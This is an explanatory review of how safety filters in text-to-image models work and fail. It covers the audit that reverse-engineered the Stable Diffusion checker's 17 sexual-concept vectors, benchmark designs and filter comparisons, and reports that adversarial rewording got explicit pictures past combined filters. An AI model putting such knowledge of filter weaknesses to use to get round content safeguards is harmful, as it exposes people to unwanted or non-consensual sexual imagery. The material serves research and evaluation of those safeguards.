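# Research on how safety filters in text-to-image generators fail to block sexual imagery

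## How image generators are filtered

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image tools in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its own products generate 4 billion images a week. Many text-to-image models learned from pictures that developers gathered from the open web, including pornography, so they can produce sexual pictures, sometimes without being asked. Developers add filters to stop this, but researchers have tested these filters since 2022, and sexual pictures have kept getting through.

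What a filter can block depends on where it operates between the training data and the user's screen.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to work by Ho and colleagues in 2020. During training, developers add noise to pictures little by little, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the software converts the prompt into numbers and fills a canvas with random noise. The network uses those numbers to estimate which part of the canvas is noise, and the software removes some of it. These last two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, until a picture remains.

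The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt may produce an explicit picture in one run and not in another. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore made two pictures from every prompt when they tested eight openly available models.

Some newer commercial generators work differently. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that is built into GPT-4o, the model that also handles text, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports OpenAI's statement that this model is autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before, as a language model does with words. The model may also use diffusion. The newsletter Interconnects offered as a best guess that an autoregressive first pass hands over to a diffusion model. A sample picture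 on OpenAI's launch page shows a whiteboard with the same order sketched on it (tokens, transformer, diffusion, pixels), which hints at this design but does not confirm it. Filters that check the prompt or the finished picture can work the same way with any kind of generator, but techniques that intervene in the denoising steps only work on models that have those steps.

### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

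Many filters rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or picture, with similar content getting similar numbers. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with their captions, places texts and pictures in the same embedding space, so a photograph of a dog in the snow ends up near the words "a dog in the snow". Diffusion models often use CLIP to turn the prompt into the numbers that steer generation. Filters use it to measure how similar a prompt or picture is to forbidden content.

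The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two embeddings and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. The fraction is at most 1, when the two vectors point the same way.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic. Suppose a filter stores the concept "nudity" as (3, 4) and checks three pictures: a nude at (4, 3), a swimmer in a bathing suit at (5, 0) and a lorry at (4, −3). All four embeddings have length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25. The nude scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, the swimmer 15 / 25 = 0.60, and the lorry (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. With a threshold of 0.8 the filter blocks only the nude, but lowering it to 0.5 blocks the swimmer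 too. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the scores don't mark where nudity begins.

### Four places to intervene

Researchers classify the safeguards in slightly different ways. *AEGIS* (2026) lists data filtering, screening after generation, guidance during generation and changes to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues separate internal defences, which act within the model, from external ones, which check the prompt or the finished picture. Together, these schemes cover four places where a developer can stop sexual content: the training data, the model itself, the prompt and the finished picture.

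Developers first filter the training data by running a detector over it and removing the images it flags. The detector works only from each picture and perhaps its caption, so it cannot account for what people will later request or what the model will learn to combine from the pictures that stay. *AEGIS* points out that the result can be no better than the detector, and detectors disagree widely. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four of them over the same 7.94 million training images. The most lenient flagged 1.21% as unsafe and the strictest 12.76%.

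The second place is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Concept erasure changes them so that the model no longer produces a chosen kind of content. A related group of methods leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from the unwanted content. Both approaches avoid having to classify the finished picture, but they need a definition of the unwanted content in advance. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that this definition is usually a single text embedding, which only coarsely represents a rule with many parts. *Concept Corrector* (2025) notes that erasure based on text often fails to cover all the prompts that lead to the same picture.

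A prompt filter checks only the user's words, before any picture exists, which makes it quick. El Khader and colleagues chose to filter prompts partly because they expected a short text to take less time and memory to process than a picture, and partly because a text filter can work with any generator that takes prompts, including video generators. The weakness is that the picture may contain things the prompt does not mention. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) notes that models trained on unfiltered web data can produce explicit content inadvertently.

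An image checker, by contrast, examines the generated picture, regardless of how the user phrased the request. One advantage of this approach, according to *Concept Corrector*, is that the prompt need not contain explicit words. However, the check happens after the operator has already used the computation to generate the picture, and an ordinary checker can only withhold the picture, not repair it. Some checkers are plain image classifiers. Others, including the one that comes with Stable Diffusion, compare the picture's embedding with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts.

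Companies usually filter at several of these points, and the full set of checks around a deployed generator is called its safety stack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes filtered training data, a check on the request, a check on everything that enters the image tool and a final check on the output. The check on what enters the image tool exists because users can now upload photographs for editing.

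### Keyword lists, embedding classifiers and language models

"Prompt filter" covers three rather different techniques.

The oldest type of filter is the keyword list, which blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden word. Anyone can read the list and explain a decision, and the check takes very little computation. But individual words are a poor guide to what a prompt means. El Khader and colleagues repeat a suggestion that Midjourney blocks words such as "breast". Applied strictly, a list of that kind would also block a recipe picture of chicken breast or a leaflet on cancer screening, and it would allow any sexual description that uses none of the listed words.

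Embedding classifiers replace the match of letters with a match of meaning. In the simplest version, the developer stores the embeddings of a set of unsafe prompts. The filter blocks a new prompt p if, for any stored prompt p*,

S(f(p), f(p*)) > τ

where f produces the embedding, S is a similarity measure such as the cosine, and τ is the threshold. (*Disciplined Diffusion* prints the formula with the opposite sign, which is right when S measures distance.) A more common version trains a classifier on labelled examples, so that it learns a boundary between safe and unsafe regions of the space. Such a filter can catch a paraphrase that no list contains. It also inherits the limits of its examples: Zhang and colleagues observe that these classifiers generalise poorly to kinds of content absent from their training sets, and that they adapt badly when the policy changes.

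The third technique uses a language model to check the prompt against a written policy. This method can take context into account, so it may treat a request for an anatomical drawing differently from a request for pornography even when the two share vocabulary. The developer can also change the rules by rewriting the policy, without collecting new examples. Zhang and colleagues, who discuss a version that judges images, add that it depends on a carefully written policy. The method also takes far more computation than a word list. Commercial developers seem to be moving toward it. OpenAI described the first check on a request to ChatGPT Images 2.0 as "safety classifiers", and for Images 2.5 it describes policy checks based on a large language model, though the new wording may not reflect a change in the system.

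The second and third techniques overlap. El Khader and colleagues took pre-trained language models and trained them further on about 250,000 prompts, roughly 60% safe and 40% unsafe. The smallest version has 67 million parameters, which is small for a language model. The result is a classifier with a fixed definition of what is unsafe, which nobody can change by editing a policy.

### Recall and false positives

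Two measures describe how well these filters work. Recall is the share of prohibited prompts or images that a filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of permitted ones that it blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts break the rules, and a filter blocks 90 of those along with 18 of the 900 permitted prompts. Its recall is 90%, and its false positive rate is 2%.

Recall means little without the second figure, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. The two usually rise and fall together. In the invented example above, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would catch more borderline nudes but also block the swimmer's picture. El Khader and colleagues made this trade-off explicit by setting up one of their classifiers in two versions, one with a threshold of 0.95 to balance the two kinds of error and one with 0.8 for uses where a missed prompt is worse than a mistaken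 refusal.

On a large service, even a low error rate blocks many permitted requests. If OpenAI's filters blocked one permitted request for every hundred pictures that users now create, they would wrongly refuse 40 million requests a week. This partly explains why companies do not set every threshold as strictly as they can.

Both measures also depend on knowing which items break the rules. In *No Safe Dose*, four detectors differed tenfold on the same pictures, so a recall figure partly reflects whose labels the researchers treated as correct.

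### Who controls the filter

On a hosted service, the company runs the model and the filters on its own computers. The user sends a prompt and gets back a picture or a refusal, and has no direct way to switch a check off. The company can also watch for patterns across many requests and tighten the filters after release. Outside researchers often cannot tell which layer blocked a request, and the system may change between tests. In 2024, El Khader and colleagues knew of no public documentation of how the filters worked in Midjourney or DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes the layers in order but does not give the thresholds.

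An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Any filter that comes with it runs on the user's own machine, where the user can turn it off. The filter can still spare people pictures they did not want and give developers who build products on the model a sensible default. But it does not stop someone determined to make explicit pictures, even if its recall is high. Without the filter, only the choices made in the training data and the weights remain, and users can change even the weights through further training.

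The same checker, with the same error rate, can be a barrier that lets some images through when users cannot control the filter, and an imperfect convenience when they can. The model's name doesn't show which case applies, because a company can run an open-weight model behind its own website, where customers have no more control over the filter than on any other hosted service.

### Nudity and consent

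Much of the public concern about sexual image generation is about whether the person shown is real and agreed to the picture, and an image that shows nudity cannot show either of these. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties non-consensual intimate imagery to real individuals, including digital depictions of the body of an identifiable person. A nudity detector may well give the same score to an invented figure in a life drawing and a fabricated nude of a colleague, since the two may be equally explicit. A sexualised picture of a real person in underwear can also stay below the detector's threshold and still do harm.

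Filter research mostly measures nudity rather than consent, largely for practical reasons. Annotators can label nudity from the picture alone, and software can label thousands of pictures automatically. NudeNet, a widely used detector, detects only nudity. Measuring consent would require facts about a person and what they agreed to, which the image file doesn't contain. A realistic test would also involve making sexual pictures of real people, which is the harm in question. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* criticises the field for reducing safety to a yes-or-no classification by tools such as NudeNet, a criticism that applies especially to consent.

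The categories in published tests follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues derived 14 subcategories from the usage policies of seven platforms and companies. Two cover sexual content, explicit and borderline, but none covers lack of consent. OpenAI warns in its card for Images 2.5 that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people. But the card reports results for "Sexual" content in one row and places "compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious figures and attempts to defeat the safeguards. A low failure rate in the "Sexual" row is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards block deepfakes.

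Developers have partial substitutes for knowing whether a person consented. They can refuse sexual requests that name a real person. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to find edits that look malicious. NIST also lists hashing, in which a service computes a short fingerprint of a confirmed abusive picture and uses it to recognise copies. Hashing relies on a person to supply information that the pixels lack, and it works only for pictures that somebody has already found and reported.

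## What the code of the Stable Diffusion safety checker revealed

Research on these filters began with an audit of the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) read the checker's source code, identified the concepts it blocked and tested it on a few pictures. Four of the five authors worked at ETH Zurich and the fifth at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They presented the audit at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's main conferences.

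Outsiders could audit Stable Diffusion's safety checker because its code was public. OpenAI, by contrast, had described DALL-E's filter in a blog post without saying exactly which concepts it blocked. Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, announced a version for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone on 22 August. The developers added the checker only three days before the public release and didn't document it, so anyone who wanted to know what it blocked had to work that out from the code.

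### How the checker decides

CLIP first turns the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. The checker then calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 stored text embeddings, which the developers made by running words or short phrases for 17 forbidden concepts through CLIP. Each concept has its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black rectangle and shows a warning.

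Three more vectors represent depictions of children. When a picture matches one of these, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds slightly, which makes it stricter about sexual content. A match does not block the picture by itself, since that would also block harmless pictures such as school photographs.

Written as a formula, the checker blocks a picture if, for at least one concept i,

cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

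where v is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is the concept's vector and tᵢ is its threshold. The adjustment a is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 if the picture's similarity to any of the three child vectors exceeds that vector's own threshold. This is the rule in the code that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, distributes in its diffusers software library. (The pseudocode in the audit's appendix has the two values of a the wrong way round, but the description in the main text is right.)

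In an invented example of the rule with two concepts, concept A has a threshold of 0.20 and concept B has a threshold of 0.19. The single child vector has a threshold of 0.20.

| Picture | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to child vector | a | Highest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted nude | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | Blocked |
| Adults on a beach | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.005 | Shown |
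| Family on a beach | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Blocked |

The two beach pictures are equally close to both concepts, and neither reaches the threshold for either one. But the family picture, an ordinary holiday scene, also matches the child vector, so the checker adds 0.01 to its similarity scores. This takes the picture over a threshold, and the checker blocks it.

The checker's real thresholds for the 17 concepts lie between 0.18 and 0.22. CLIP gives fairly low similarity scores even to a text and a picture that belong together. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes how the research group LAION used CLIP to assemble a large set of captioned pictures, keeping pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. On this scale an adjustment of 0.01 is noticeable, equal to a quarter of the distance between the checker's lowest and highest thresholds.

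The developers knew about the trade-off between recall and false positives. According to a comment in the code, a higher starting value for *a* makes the filter stronger "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". They left the value at 0. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022), who had worked on content moderation, saw this line as a sign of how much the filter still relied on human judgement.

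### What the 17 concepts covered

The developers published the concepts only as vectors, without the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they did this to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers still identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and for the other two they found phrases with cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored vectors. After releasing the paper, they learned that LAION, which had helped to create Stable Diffusion, had a plain list of the concepts in one of its public code repositories. The list confirmed their results and included the two missing phrases. However, nothing connected it to the checker, and the developers had not mentioned it when someone publicly asked them what the concepts were.

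All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, with none for violence or gore. The checker blocked none of the violent pictures the authors generated, even those showing children. The child vectors made no difference because they only lower the thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts. The authors also found no limits on realistic pictures of real people. The checker even missed some of the sexual content it targeted.

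The gap in coverage is the audit's firmest result because it follows from how the checker works. The checker can block a violent picture only if the picture also happens to resemble one of the sexual concepts on its list, so it should miss most violent pictures. A test on sample pictures could have shown only that the checker missed the violent pictures in that sample.

The gap in covering violence was not clearly a mistake. A filter for sexual content does not have to cover violence, and a developer who knows its scope can add a second filter. But developers had no documentation of that scope. Even now, Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, a documentation page for a 2026 version of the library, describes the checker as estimating whether pictures "could be considered offensive or harmful", which most readers would take to include violence.

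### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

Rando and colleagues also found false positives. They generated 15 pictures of a prominent US politician in swimwear from the same description, changing only the starting noise. The checker blocked 8 of them, although the request was harmless. It blocked nothing when they replaced him with another politician, a film actress, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, so the swimwear alone cannot explain the result. Pictures of the first politician lay close to a forbidden concept in CLIP's embedding space, and they attribute this to an unexpected association in CLIP.

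Fifteen pictures are too few to give a precise rate. A 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 15 runs from about 27% to 79%. The contrast with the other subjects is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers investigated the problem after noticing it by accident. Their experiment cannot show how many other people the checker treats this way.

Other users ran into similar errors. One of them shared abstract images that the checker placed close to both the sexual concepts and the child vectors. Boykis got a black rectangle when trying to generate a picture of dolphins for a blog post. The code calculates a separate score for every concept but returns only a yes or no for each picture, so Boykis could tell that the picture was too close to one of the 17 concepts, but not which one.

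Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, ran the checker on a much larger and more ordinary sample as part of research on demographic bias. They took 4,614 captions of web pictures with people in them and generated one picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The checker flagged 36 of the generated pictures, or just under 0.8%. Even if all 36 were harmless, it rarely blocked harmless pictures made from everyday captions. But the rate can be much higher for particular subjects. The checker blocked about half of the pictures of one man in swimwear.

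Garcia and colleagues also found that women appeared in 35.04% of the original pictures but accounted for 51.61% of the flags. The sample is small: 51.61% corresponds to 16 of 31 pictures (presumably the flagged ones with a usable gender label), where a proportional share would be about 11. The researchers could not tell whether Stable Diffusion drew women more explicitly or the checker was more likely to flag pictures of women. People would have to label the pictures for nudity without seeing the checker's results to separate the two explanations.

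### Why similarity is only a proxy for a policy

A content policy sets out what people may make or see, and it may depend on facts outside the picture, such as consent. The checker instead measures how close a picture is to 17 words or phrases in CLIP's embedding space. Explicit pictures tend to be close to explicit words, but a picture's closeness to those words can differ from whether a policy allows it.

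One reason is that CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so similarity reflects which words and pictures tend to appear together. A subject that often appears alongside sexual words could be close to a sexual concept even in a picture that shows nothing sexual. This may have happened with the politician, though the audit did not trace the cause.

CLIP's associations can also be offensive. Birhane and colleagues report that in one test by CLIP's developers, CLIP had roughly a 14% chance of putting pictures of Black people into categories for animals or criminals. They argued that such associations made CLIP a poor choice for filtering training data, and the same concern applies to a checker that uses CLIP. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, quotes a warning from CLIP's developers that biases "can depend significantly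 on class design", meaning the choice of categories. If that holds for the checker too, replacing one forbidden phrase with a near-synonym could change whose pictures it blocks.

The formula is also limited because each of the 17 comparisons can only count against a picture. The developers therefore could not write an exception for medical diagrams or classical paintings. They could only raise a threshold, which would also let through more of the pictures they wanted to block.

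Whether a blocked picture counts as an error depends on the policy. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) decided against using the checker to score their method for reducing inappropriate content because they considered its false positive rate too high. However, they counted only exposed genitals as sexually inappropriate and accepted other provocative pictures. Under a stricter policy, some of the checker's "false positives" would be correct decisions. Such borderline cases probably also help explain why they considered the rate high when Garcia and colleagues saw so few flags, since prompts that tend to produce provocative pictures give the checker many more of these cases than everyday captions do. Schramowski and colleagues still thought the checker suitable for warning users and for hiding pictures that might be inappropriate.

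The design did have practical advantages. The developers did not need to collect and label thousands of explicit pictures to train a classifier, and they could add a concept by storing one more vector. They also already knew CLIP, because Stable Diffusion used the text half of the same model. These advantages were probably important for a checker that they added days before a public release.

### What the code could not show

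The audit could not establish how often the checker failed in use. The code determines what happens to a picture with given similarity scores, but the scores of real pictures depend on what people request and how the generator draws it. A threshold of 0.19 might therefore miss 5% of explicit pictures or 50%. Measuring the miss rate would require a representative sample of pictures labelled by people. Rando and colleagues made their pictures to illustrate particular problems and stated that their analysis was not exhaustive.

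The developers have not filled this gap. At the time of the audit, the checker had no model card, the standard document that describes a model and its tests. CompVis now provides one, but the sections for training data, testing data, metrics and results each say "More information needed", and the card does not name the 17 concepts. The developers may have tested the checker without publishing the results, or they may never have tested it systematically.

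Later researchers compared the checker with human judgements, and it performed poorly. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that it flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it agreed with human labels on 59.0% of 400 pictures, compared with 73.5% and 89.2% for two other classifiers. Both samples included unsafe content that the checker was never designed to detect, such as violence, so neither figure measures the share of sexual pictures it catches.

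Code also cannot show how many people leave a filter on. According to Boykis, people with a powerful enough graphics card could download a version of Stable Diffusion without a filter in 2022, while the version in Hugging Face's library included the checker. The audit applies only to the Hugging Face version, not to websites that offered the same model with additional filters of their own.

### The checker since 2022

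The filter's developers acknowledged to Rando and colleagues that it was far from perfect. The researchers urged developers to document their filters and publish known weaknesses. Two years later, the checker was still the main reference point for research on open models. El Khader and colleagues called it the only open-source option made specifically for diffusion models. They used the audit's findings as a starting point for their own prompt filter, which they trained to recognise violence as well as nudity.

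Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.38.0 of its library, from 2026, still lists the checker as a component of the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, the ready-made software that runs the model from prompt to picture.

El Khader and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most diffusion models used the library's filter, but posts on Hugging Face's user forum suggest that some later versions of Stable Diffusion did not use it by default. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik noticed that the pipeline for version 2.1 did not specify a checker, and a reply confirmed it. An undated answer in another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, reports the same for SDXL, a later and larger model. Developers could attach the 2022 checker, with the same 17 concepts, to either model themselves. If they did not, the pipeline showed users every picture unchecked.

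## Tests of filters on fixed sets of prompts and pictures

Researchers can measure how often a filter fails by running it on a set of prompts or pictures with known labels and comparing its decisions with those labels. They can also compare several filters by running them on the same set. The results depend heavily on how the set's makers chose the items, though, and two well-known sets lead to opposite conclusions about whether keyword lists work.

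### The first prompt sets

In 2022, *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), an early set of test prompts. The researchers chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. They searched for each one on Lexica, a public gallery of images made with Stable Diffusion, and collected the prompts from up to 250 of the closest matches. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts.

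Lexica's search used CLIP to match the keyword to pictures rather than to the wording of prompts, so I2P contains many prompts that led to an objectionable picture without using objectionable words. An automatic detector of abusive language rated only 1.5% of I2P's prompts as toxic. The researchers concluded that suppressing "bad" words does not reliably prevent problematic pictures. The detector covers toxic language in general, so a list of sexual terms might have caught more of the sexual prompts.

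The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a filter to make ten pictures from each prompt. They counted a picture as inappropriate if it was flagged by either of two classifiers: NudeNet, which detects nudity, or Q16, which detects offensive content more generally. By this measure, 39% of all pictures and 35% of those from the sexual prompts were inappropriate. The 35% may include pictures without nudity, since Q16 could flag a picture for another reason. Q16 also flagged some harmless pictures, an error rate the researchers estimated at roughly 9%.

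In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), whose group later tested image classifiers, sorted unsafe pictures into five categories and ran four sets of prompts through four models. They found that 14.56% of the pictures were unsafe. This is well below I2P's 39%, but it doesn't mean the models were safer, because the average depends on how many of the prompts invite unsafe content.

*PromptGuard* (2025) used I2P's violent, political and disturbing prompts but left out the sexually explicit ones because of their "relatively low quality". It also reported that several of I2P's category labels were wrong.

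### How researchers built T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues released T2I-RiskyPrompt in 2025 as a larger and cleaner alternative. They started with 12,251 prompts. Most of the sexual ones came from older sets, including I2P. They produced new prompts for categories underrepresented in those sets, such as copyright infringement.

A language model then rewrote each prompt as a fluent description that emphasised its category. To limit near-copies, the researchers discarded any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another exceeded 0.8. GPT-4o assigned the remaining prompts to categories, and people checked its choices.

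Zhang and colleagues then made four pictures from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, another open model, and threw out the prompts whose pictures did not show the intended content. Finally, people recorded which visible elements in the pictures broke the rules. The resulting set has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. The "explicit pornography" category covers nudity and sexual acts, and "borderline pornography" covers suggestive poses or clothing.

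These steps had the intended effect. When the researchers made one picture per prompt with each of eight models, 74% of the pictures from T2I-RiskyPrompt were risky, compared with 32% for I2P and 46% for *Unsafe Diffusion*. T2I-RiskyPrompt's prompts were also much clearer, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. They averaged 86, compared with 2,587 for I2P.

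A set like this is good for testing whether a filter stops requests that would otherwise succeed. But it is a poor measure of how often ordinary use produces sexual pictures, because the researchers removed most of the prompts that failed. The selection also affects comparisons between models. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average risk of the eight models in the main test, but it was also one of the two models the researchers used to decide which prompts to keep.

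### What the risk ratio counts

Zhang and colleagues made two pictures from each prompt and report their results as a risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one picture broke the rules.

This way of counting produces higher figures than counting pictures. If every picture has the same chance p of breaking the rules, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of k pictures does so is

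1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each picture has a 10% chance of being violating, the chance of getting at least one violating picture is 19% with two pictures (1 − 0.9²) and about 65% with ten. This increase comes only from the number of tries, since the chance per picture stays the same.

In practice, some prompts produce violating pictures more often than others, which complicates the conversion. For example, suppose two hypothetical sets each contain 1,000 prompts, with two pictures made from each prompt. In the first set, every picture has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, so about 190 prompts produce at least one violating picture and count as successful. In the second, 100 prompts always produce violating pictures and the other 900 never do, so 100 count. The risk ratios are about 19% and 10%, although about one picture in ten breaks the rules in both sets. With two pictures per prompt, the share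 of violating pictures can be anywhere from half the risk ratio to equal to it.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* used a measure that rises even more steeply with the number of tries. It estimated the percentage of inappropriate pictures in the worst batch a user should expect from 25 prompts. For the unfiltered model, this was 96%, while the average across all prompts was 39%. The worst case is useful because one bad batch may be enough to upset a user, but comparing it with another study's average would be misleading.

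Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without filters. For explicit pornography, the models' risk ratios ranged from 0.208 for PixArt-alpha to 0.976 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers suspected that PixArt-alpha's developers had built in some suppression of sexual content, because the model's pictures often failed to match explicit requests.

### Five filters on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues then attached filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that almost always generated what the explicit prompts described. Two of the filters checked the prompt, two checked the finished picture, and a fifth combined all four. The table shows the risk ratio that remained with each filter.

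| Filter | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.790 |
| Keyword list | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.119 |
| Text classifier | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.170 |
| CLIP image classifier | 0.172 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Q16 image classifier | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.510 |
| All four combined | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.089 |

Both text filters stopped nearly all the explicit prompts. The CLIP image classifier, trained to recognise sexual pictures, still let through at least one explicit picture for 17.2% of the prompts. The combination let none through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that risks are generally easier to identify in a prompt than in a picture, because words tend to express them directly while pictures vary much more.

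Q16 did poorly because it compares a picture's embedding with two learned vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and its training examples covered things like harm and degradation. In a separate test on labelled pictures from the benchmark, it recognised only 10.5% of the explicit pictures but 88.5% of the bloody ones. The CLIP classifier recognised 97.8% of the explicit pictures but only 2.2% of the bloody ones. Either one, used alone as a general safety filter, would miss most pictures in one of these categories.

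The combined filter's perfect score applies only to the benchmark's prompts as written. The same study also ran an adversarial test with 50 prompts per category, in which deliberate rewording got explicit pictures past the combined filter for up to 48% of the prompts.

### Why the text filters did so well

The keyword list had an unusual advantage because Zhang and colleagues made it from the same benchmark prompts they tested it on. They considered an existing public list too narrow, so they had GPT-4o extract the important words from every prompt and kept roughly the 20 most common for most categories. The list matched 97.9% of the explicit prompts, which fits the 2.1% that still produced explicit pictures.

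This shows that a few words can summarise a known collection. A filter in use has to catch prompts that its developers have never seen, which is harder. The researchers could have estimated how well the list generalises by extracting the words from half of the prompts and testing the list on the other half.

The rewriting step probably helped both text filters. A language model had revised the prompts to emphasise their category, so the wording usually made the forbidden content explicit. Real users may write fragments, misspell words or describe an explicit scene only indirectly. Word-based filtering looks far less effective on I2P, which has real prompts and a toxicity rate of 1.5%. Results on the two sets probably differ more because of how researchers assembled the prompts than because of any change in the filters.

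The risk ratio can also be higher for an image checker than for a prompt filter with the same miss rate. A prompt filter can block both pictures with one decision, while an image checker has to catch each picture separately. If both pictures from each prompt are explicit and each filter misses 10% of the items it checks, the prompt filter lets explicit pictures through for 10% of prompts. The image checker does so for 19%, if its errors on the two pictures are independent.

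Double counting cannot fully explain the CLIP classifier's result. The classifier missed 2.2% of the labelled explicit pictures, so two pictures per prompt should give a risk ratio of at most 4.4%, but the researchers measured 17.2%. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be harder to recognise than the labelled pictures, which came from newer models. The researchers also used a small language model that can process images to judge whether each picture contained the forbidden elements, and its errors may have raised the ratio. It was right about 91.8% of the time on average, and when it mistook a harmless picture for an explicit one, the picture counted as a miss by the filter.

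The comparison suggests that clear requests for pornography are easy to recognise in text, and that a classifier made for sexual pictures catches far more of them than one made for offensive content in general. It does not establish that keyword lists are better than image checkers in ordinary use.

### Testing with harmless prompts as well

The comparison used only risky prompts, so Zhang and colleagues could not measure false positives. This matters especially for the keyword list, which includes ordinary words such as "action" and "physical". A strict match would block a request for an action film poster or a physical map of Europe. The researchers used 3,000 harmless captions to check whether changes to the model itself reduced picture quality, but they did not report how many of these captions the filters would have blocked.

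I2P has the same limitation. *Latent Guard* (2024), which proposed its own prompt filter, addressed it by adding harmless captions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. It scored filters by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. On the combined set, *Latent Guard*'s filter scored 0.749, while a simpler method based on CLIP similarity scored 0.299, which is worse than guessing.

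An AUC of 0.749 means that the filter rated a safe caption as more likely to be unsafe than an unsafe prompt in about a quarter of pairs. Adding COCO captions also makes the test fairly easy, because they describe everyday scenes and few come close to the boundary of a sexual content policy. A filter could separate them perfectly from I2P's prompts and still block a museum's request for a picture of a marble nude.

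### Tests on labelled pictures

Testing image checkers requires labelled pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses real pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and AI-made pictures from Lexica. The researchers found candidates by searching both sources with 158 keywords for the 11 categories in OpenAI's DALL-E content policy at the time.

Two of the researchers labelled each picture independently, and a third joined in when they disagreed. They dropped 2,786 pictures that were too blurry or unclear to judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. Unlike T2I-RiskyPrompt, this set can reveal both misses and false positives.

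The labels themselves are uncertain. Qu and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. They got 0.47, which is usually considered moderate. If careful people working from the same definitions disagree that often, some of a classifier's apparent errors will be reasonable judgements.

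The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both parts are. These are the results for sexual pictures:

| Classifier | Real pictures | AI-made pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
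| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

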